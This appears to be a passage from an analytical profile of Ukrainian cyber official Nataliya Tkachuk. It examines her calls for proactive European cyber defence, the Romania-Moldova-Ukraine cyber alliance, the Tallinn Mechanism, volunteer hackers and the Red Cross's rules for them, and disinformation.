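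### From cyber weapons to a shared defence

On 13 June 2022 she spoke online to the Future of Democracy Summit in Helsingborg, Sweden. According to the NSDC's notice, she said that victory depended partly on whether partners supplied offensive weapons and "cyber weapons". The NSDC did not report which cyber weapons she meant. She also thanked the United States "for fighting on Ukraine's side in this global cyber war". General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, had recently spoken of American offensive cyber operations supporting Ukraine, but the US government did not consider itself a party to the war.

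At the Munich Cyber Security Conference in February 2025, Tkachuk told officials, business leaders, intelligence experts and academics that Russia was waging a full-scale cyberwar against the EU as well as Ukraine. She asked European states to act jointly and "more proactively", and said Ukraine was ready to share its experience. Later that month, at an event on cybersecurity education, she called EU countries "even more vulnerable" to Russian cyber aggression than Ukraine, as the NSDC reported in *Nataliya Tkachuk* (2025).

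On 11 March she spoke online to the Security Committee of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's confidence-building measures for cyberspace are voluntary steps, such as keeping contact points for use in a crisis. Tkachuk called these measures important but asked for "more effective joint tools" against Russia, according to the NSDC's *Evolution of Cyber Threats in the OSCE Region of Responsibility* (2025). The OSCE was unlikely to agree on such tools because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

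In April 2025, she spoke at a symposium of Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that helps EU and NATO countries counter hybrid threats. She said the EU lacked the people, technology, organisation and laws to counter Russia effectively. She called for a European system of proactive cyber defence that would include offensive operations, and offered Ukrainian experience, technology and staff as its basis. The NSDC's *Cyber operations, cognitive warfare, artificial intelligence in military conflicts* adds that speakers proposed a joint EU-Ukraine mechanism, possibly with a competence centre in Kyiv.

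The NSDC places this event in Helsinki. *Seventh Cyber Power Symposium explored the AI-driven future of hybrid threats* (Hybrid CoE, 2025) describes a virtual event on 23 April and does not mention Tkachuk. The two accounts use different names for the symposium but are probably about the same one, since the edition number and subject match. Tkachuk met Finnish officials and companies during her visit, so she may have joined an online event from Helsinki.

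At a conference on critical infrastructure in Baku in October 2025, Tkachuk advised every country to organise cyber volunteers before it needs them. She also said that only one cyberattack had seriously affected Ukraine's defence capabilities, an attack on a European company that supplied satellite communications to the armed forces. The news agency Report gave the company's name as "Assad", most likely a mishearing of KA-SAT, the satellite network that Russia attacked on the day of the invasion. Tkachuk noted that Ukraine was not directly responsible for protecting the company. The case is a good argument for common defence, because Ukraine's army relied on a system that Ukraine could not protect by itself.

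At a hearing on 29 January 2026, Tkachuk told the European Parliament's committees on defence and on industry that Europe needed a "proactive, collective cyber defense" that could deter Russia and inflict real losses on it. Ukraine's practical requests were for shared cyber intelligence, joint exercises and operational coordination. According to the NSDC, the Ukrainian side also urged Europe to see Ukraine as a provider of security and not only as a recipient of aid.

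Ukraine still needed that aid, so the offer did not replace the requests. The offer also served Ukraine's interests, because European operations against Russian hackers would hit some of the same people who attack Ukraine.

### The case for striking back, and the objections

Tkachuk begins her case for proactive cyber defence by claiming that Russia already attacks EU states. At the European Parliament she cited a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy infrastructure, which she attributed to hackers linked to the Russian state. That example supports her claim, but she also described a "growing destructive trend", and the NSDC's account of the hearing includes no second example of a destructive attack.

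She then argues that protection alone does not deter Russia. *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, similarly argues that many Russian acts of aggression after 2014 had few apparent consequences for the Kremlin, and that Europe must now compel it to scale back.

Ukraine's own experience doesn't fit this argument well. Tkachuk says Ukrainian volunteers have carried out retaliatory operations against Russia, but CERT-UA still recorded far more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. A government that has accepted the losses of a full-scale invasion is unlikely to stop hacking because of damage online. Deterrence may work better for EU states, which Russia is not openly fighting. Counterattacks can also disrupt hackers without deterring them, which may be the stronger reason to launch them.

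Some people who are wary of her solution also say that Europe lacks the necessary law. Bendiek and Bund (2023) wrote in *Shifting Paradigms in Europe's Approach to Cyber Defence* that EU documents called for investment in active cyber defence while the legal and political powers to use it "remain ill-defined". At the Munich conference in 2026, representatives of Germany's foreign intelligence service and armed forces said they still lacked suitable legal rules, according to heise's *MCSC*.

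Bendiek and Bund argue that the EU and its members have a duty to settle the rules before they use such measures, and they warn of a gradual militarisation of cyberspace. Tkachuk, by contrast, lists the missing law alongside missing staff and equipment among the gaps Europe needs to fill.

The Center for European Policy Analysis reported that the Dutch government says it is infiltrating hacker groups' systems, and that Finland's 2024 strategy includes countermeasures (CEPA). Tkachuk's description of the EU's weakness is too sweeping if it includes the member states' own capabilities.

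The main worry about escalation is that the other side cannot easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. Hackers also work through computers in third countries, so a counterstrike could damage systems in a state outside the conflict. EU Cyber Direct's *The Risk of Making Offensive Cyber the New Shiny Silver Bullet* (2026) called for a clear view of the pros and cons before Europe embraces offensive operations.

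The EU also uses cyber sanctions. It did so for the sixth time in March 2026, bringing the list to 19 people and seven entities, according to EU Cyber Direct. One speaker in Munich suggested that Europe could respond to an attack on its railways by taking money from crypto accounts rather than attacking railways further east.

Tkachuk has acknowledged part of the legal problem. The Record's *Red Cross releases ethical guidelines for hacktivists in war* cited an earlier interview in which she said that no clear rules allowed a state to respond to a cyberattack as it would to a physical one. She has also said that Ukraine's planned Cyber Forces must comply with national and international law and answer to democratic civilian control. I found no response from her to the escalation objection.

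By October 2021 she was calling for Cyber Forces, and a working group in the NSDC staff was already preparing legal proposals (NSDC, *Cyber troops can become our asymmetric response to the aggressor*, 2021). In January 2026 the General Staff and military intelligence still had objections to the bill to create them, and officials agreed to send those objections to the parliamentary committee (NSDC, *Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349*, 2026). Ukraine has much more experience of cyberwar than the EU, but it has also struggled to settle the law and organisation of cyber forces.

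### The alliance with Romania and Moldova

The Cyber Alliance for Regional Resilience is the closest thing so far to the shared defence she wants. Tkachuk signed its founding memorandum for Ukraine in Kyiv on 20 February 2026, alongside the heads of the Romanian and Moldovan cybersecurity agencies. The three countries had agreed in Chernivtsi in July 2025 to deepen their cooperation, as Năstase (2026) reported in *Ukraine, Romania and the Republic of Moldova establish the Cyber Alliance*.

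The memorandum provides for joint training and the exchange of information about threats. A member under serious attack can formally ask the others for help, which they give within the limits of their own laws. Other countries may join, and the organisers said several had shown interest, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine, Romania and Moldova signed a memorandum* (2026).

Tkachuk calls it the world's first regional "hybrid alliance", meaning that it covers information attacks as well as cyberattacks. She told dev.ua that it also includes offensive cyber actions where each country's law allows them. The Romanian agency's press release, which Năstase quotes at length, refers to resilience, coordinated response and mutual assistance, but not to offensive action. The partners may have emphasised different parts of the text. The condition about national law means that the memorandum gives no country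 new powers to attack.

There is little public evidence yet of what the alliance has done. A joint Romanian, Ukrainian and Moldovan team took part in Locked Shields, a large international cyber defence exercise, and finished outside the top three, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). No member is publicly known to have asked the others for help during a real attack.

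### The Tallinn Mechanism

Most of the practical help still goes to Ukraine. The Tallinn Mechanism, which began in December 2023, coordinates civilian cyber aid from 14 countries. In a joint statement after their London meeting in March 2026, its members said they had committed €302.6 million since it began. More than 25 projects for state bodies and critical infrastructure were complete or under way by then, according to the NSDC's *Ukrainian Delegation and Tallinn Mechanism Partners Meet in London* (2026). The NCCC works with the office that coordinates the projects.

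The completed work is worth much less. That office's first seven finished projects were worth nearly €6 million, according to EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact* (2026). More than 20 other projects were in progress, and donors also provide help through bilateral agreements, so the rest of the money is not necessarily idle. The NSDC is one of the beneficiaries, which gives Tkachuk an institutional interest in the mechanism's success.

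She told dev.ua that the mechanism had become key as direct American support changed, and that the US retreat had encouraged Europeans "to create something of their own". But the mechanism began while Joe Biden was president, and the United States is a member. European countries did not create it in response to American cuts, though they may well have taken on more of the work since.

The mechanism funds civilian protection, not the offensive capability she has asked for since 2022. In June 2026 Ukraine also gained access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which lets it call on European specialists during a large attack, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

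### Volunteer hackers

Tkachuk has praised volunteer hackers since the first months of the war. In her 2022 interview with The Record, she thanked cyber volunteers around the world but said the authorities had not considered pardons for hackers who joined the war effort. In Baku, she said about 300,000 people from Ukraine and abroad had helped defend critical infrastructure and had carried out retaliatory operations. She said their group, the IT Army, had formed almost spontaneously and without coordinating with the government.

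The figure probably counts followers rather than active hackers. The IT Army's Telegram channel had 160,000 members in October 2023, according to the BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict*, and anyone could join without taking part in an attack. The government was also more involved than "spontaneously" suggests. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, publicly called for volunteers two days after the invasion, and The Record wrote in 2023 that Ukrainian officials were openly encouraging people to join.

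The state's role matters because of objections the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in October 2023. The law of war does not forbid civilians to hack military targets, but the ICRC warned that civilian hackers had disrupted banks, hospitals and railways, and that they could make themselves lawful targets for an enemy's bullets and missiles. An enemy that captures them may prosecute them as criminals, whereas captured soldiers become prisoners of war. The more civilians take part, the harder it is to tell civilians from combatants, which puts other civilians at greater risk.

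The ICRC set out eight rules for hackers, including a ban on attacking civilian objects and a duty to obey the rules even if the enemy does not. It also reminded governments that they are legally responsible for hackers who act on their instructions, and that they must not encourage unlawful attacks.

The IT Army told the BBC that it would "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that healthcare was already off limits. At the time, its targets included banks and railways. Under the ICRC's definition, an attack must damage, destroy or disable something, so it is arguable whether briefly taking a website offline would break the rule on civilian objects.

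Other Ukrainian groups rejected the rules outright. In *'War has no rules'*, The Record reported that Sean Townsend of the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance called hacking one of the most humane ways to attack an enemy's infrastructure. His organization is a hacker group with no connection to the alliance of the three states. The law protects civilian targets from hacking as well as bombing, even though hacking is usually more humane.

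No direct reply from Tkachuk to the Red Cross has been found. In Baku she said that Ukraine was working on a cyber reserve, cyber teams and a legal framework for volunteers. A reserve could meet part of the Red Cross's objection. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) advises states to avoid bringing civilians close to hostilities, and otherwise to integrate them into the armed forces or at least inform them of the risks. In 2021 Tkachuk described a reserve in which young people would serve in the military and then form a pool of specialists, which fits that advice. A law that only legalised civilian volunteers would still leave them exposed to the risks of being close to hostilities.

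An August 2025 bill on involving private specialists in cyber defence shows how much work remains. Parliament's research service supported the bill's aim but found that it did not define "private sector" or "civil society". The service also criticised a plan to make a single professional body with compulsory membership the specialists' only representative in dealings with the state.

### Disinformation

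Tkachuk treats disinformation as part of the same Russian campaign as hacking. In Munich she said that Russia's main goal in cyberspace was to influence society, including by manipulating elections to bring politicians friendlier to Russia to power. In her 2026 interviews she put intelligence gathering first, though she was speaking mainly about attacks on Ukraine.

Her example in Munich was Romania, where in December 2024 the Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign. Two months after the Munich speech, at the Hybrid CoE symposium, she predicted that Russia would keep building its capacity for disinformation and interference in European elections even after full-scale fighting in Ukraine stopped. Nobody can test that forecast yet, but Russia would have reason to want friendlier governments in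 Europe even without the war.

She has sought help from social media companies. In December 2023 she thanked Facebook's owner, Meta, for moderating content and blocking Russian propaganda, according to the NSDC's *NCCC Steps Up Cooperation with Meta* (2023). But later, at the Munich conference, she warned that reducing the detection and moderation of manipulative content gave Russia new opportunities, a particular problem because most large platforms fall under US jurisdiction.

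Tkachuk told a media literacy conference in October 2024 that journalists and civil society had traditionally done much to build Ukraine's resilience to disinformation, and that the state must supply a unified strategic approach. The information resilience working group, whose results she presented in 2026, follows the same idea.

### Artificial intelligence

Very little of what her office has published about AI is in her own words. In its report on the Hybrid CoE symposium, the NSDC wrote that "the experts" saw a need for national AI models and considered regulation alone insufficient against malicious uses of AI. It did not attribute either view to Tkachuk, though she may share them. Hybrid CoE's summary describes AI as both a defensive tool and a threat multiplier, and mentions neither national models nor the limits of regulation.

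In June 2026 she cited the development of AI as one of the factors behind the new cybersecurity strategy, according to the NSDC. Searches in English and Ukrainian found no statement in her own words about disinformation made with AI.

### Women and students in cybersecurity

Tkachuk also encourages young people, especially women, to enter cybersecurity. In February 2025 she met students through SheCyber Hub, a project that holds monthly meetings between cybersecurity students and women leaders in the profession. She told them that the NCCC supported such projects and called on other institutions to join, according to an NSDC notice of 26 February 2025.

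At a conference on women in cybersecurity in Baku that October, she said that every country should create equal opportunities for women and men. One reason she gave, according to the news outlet Report, was that Ukraine greatly needs people to protect its networks and critical infrastructure while the war continues.
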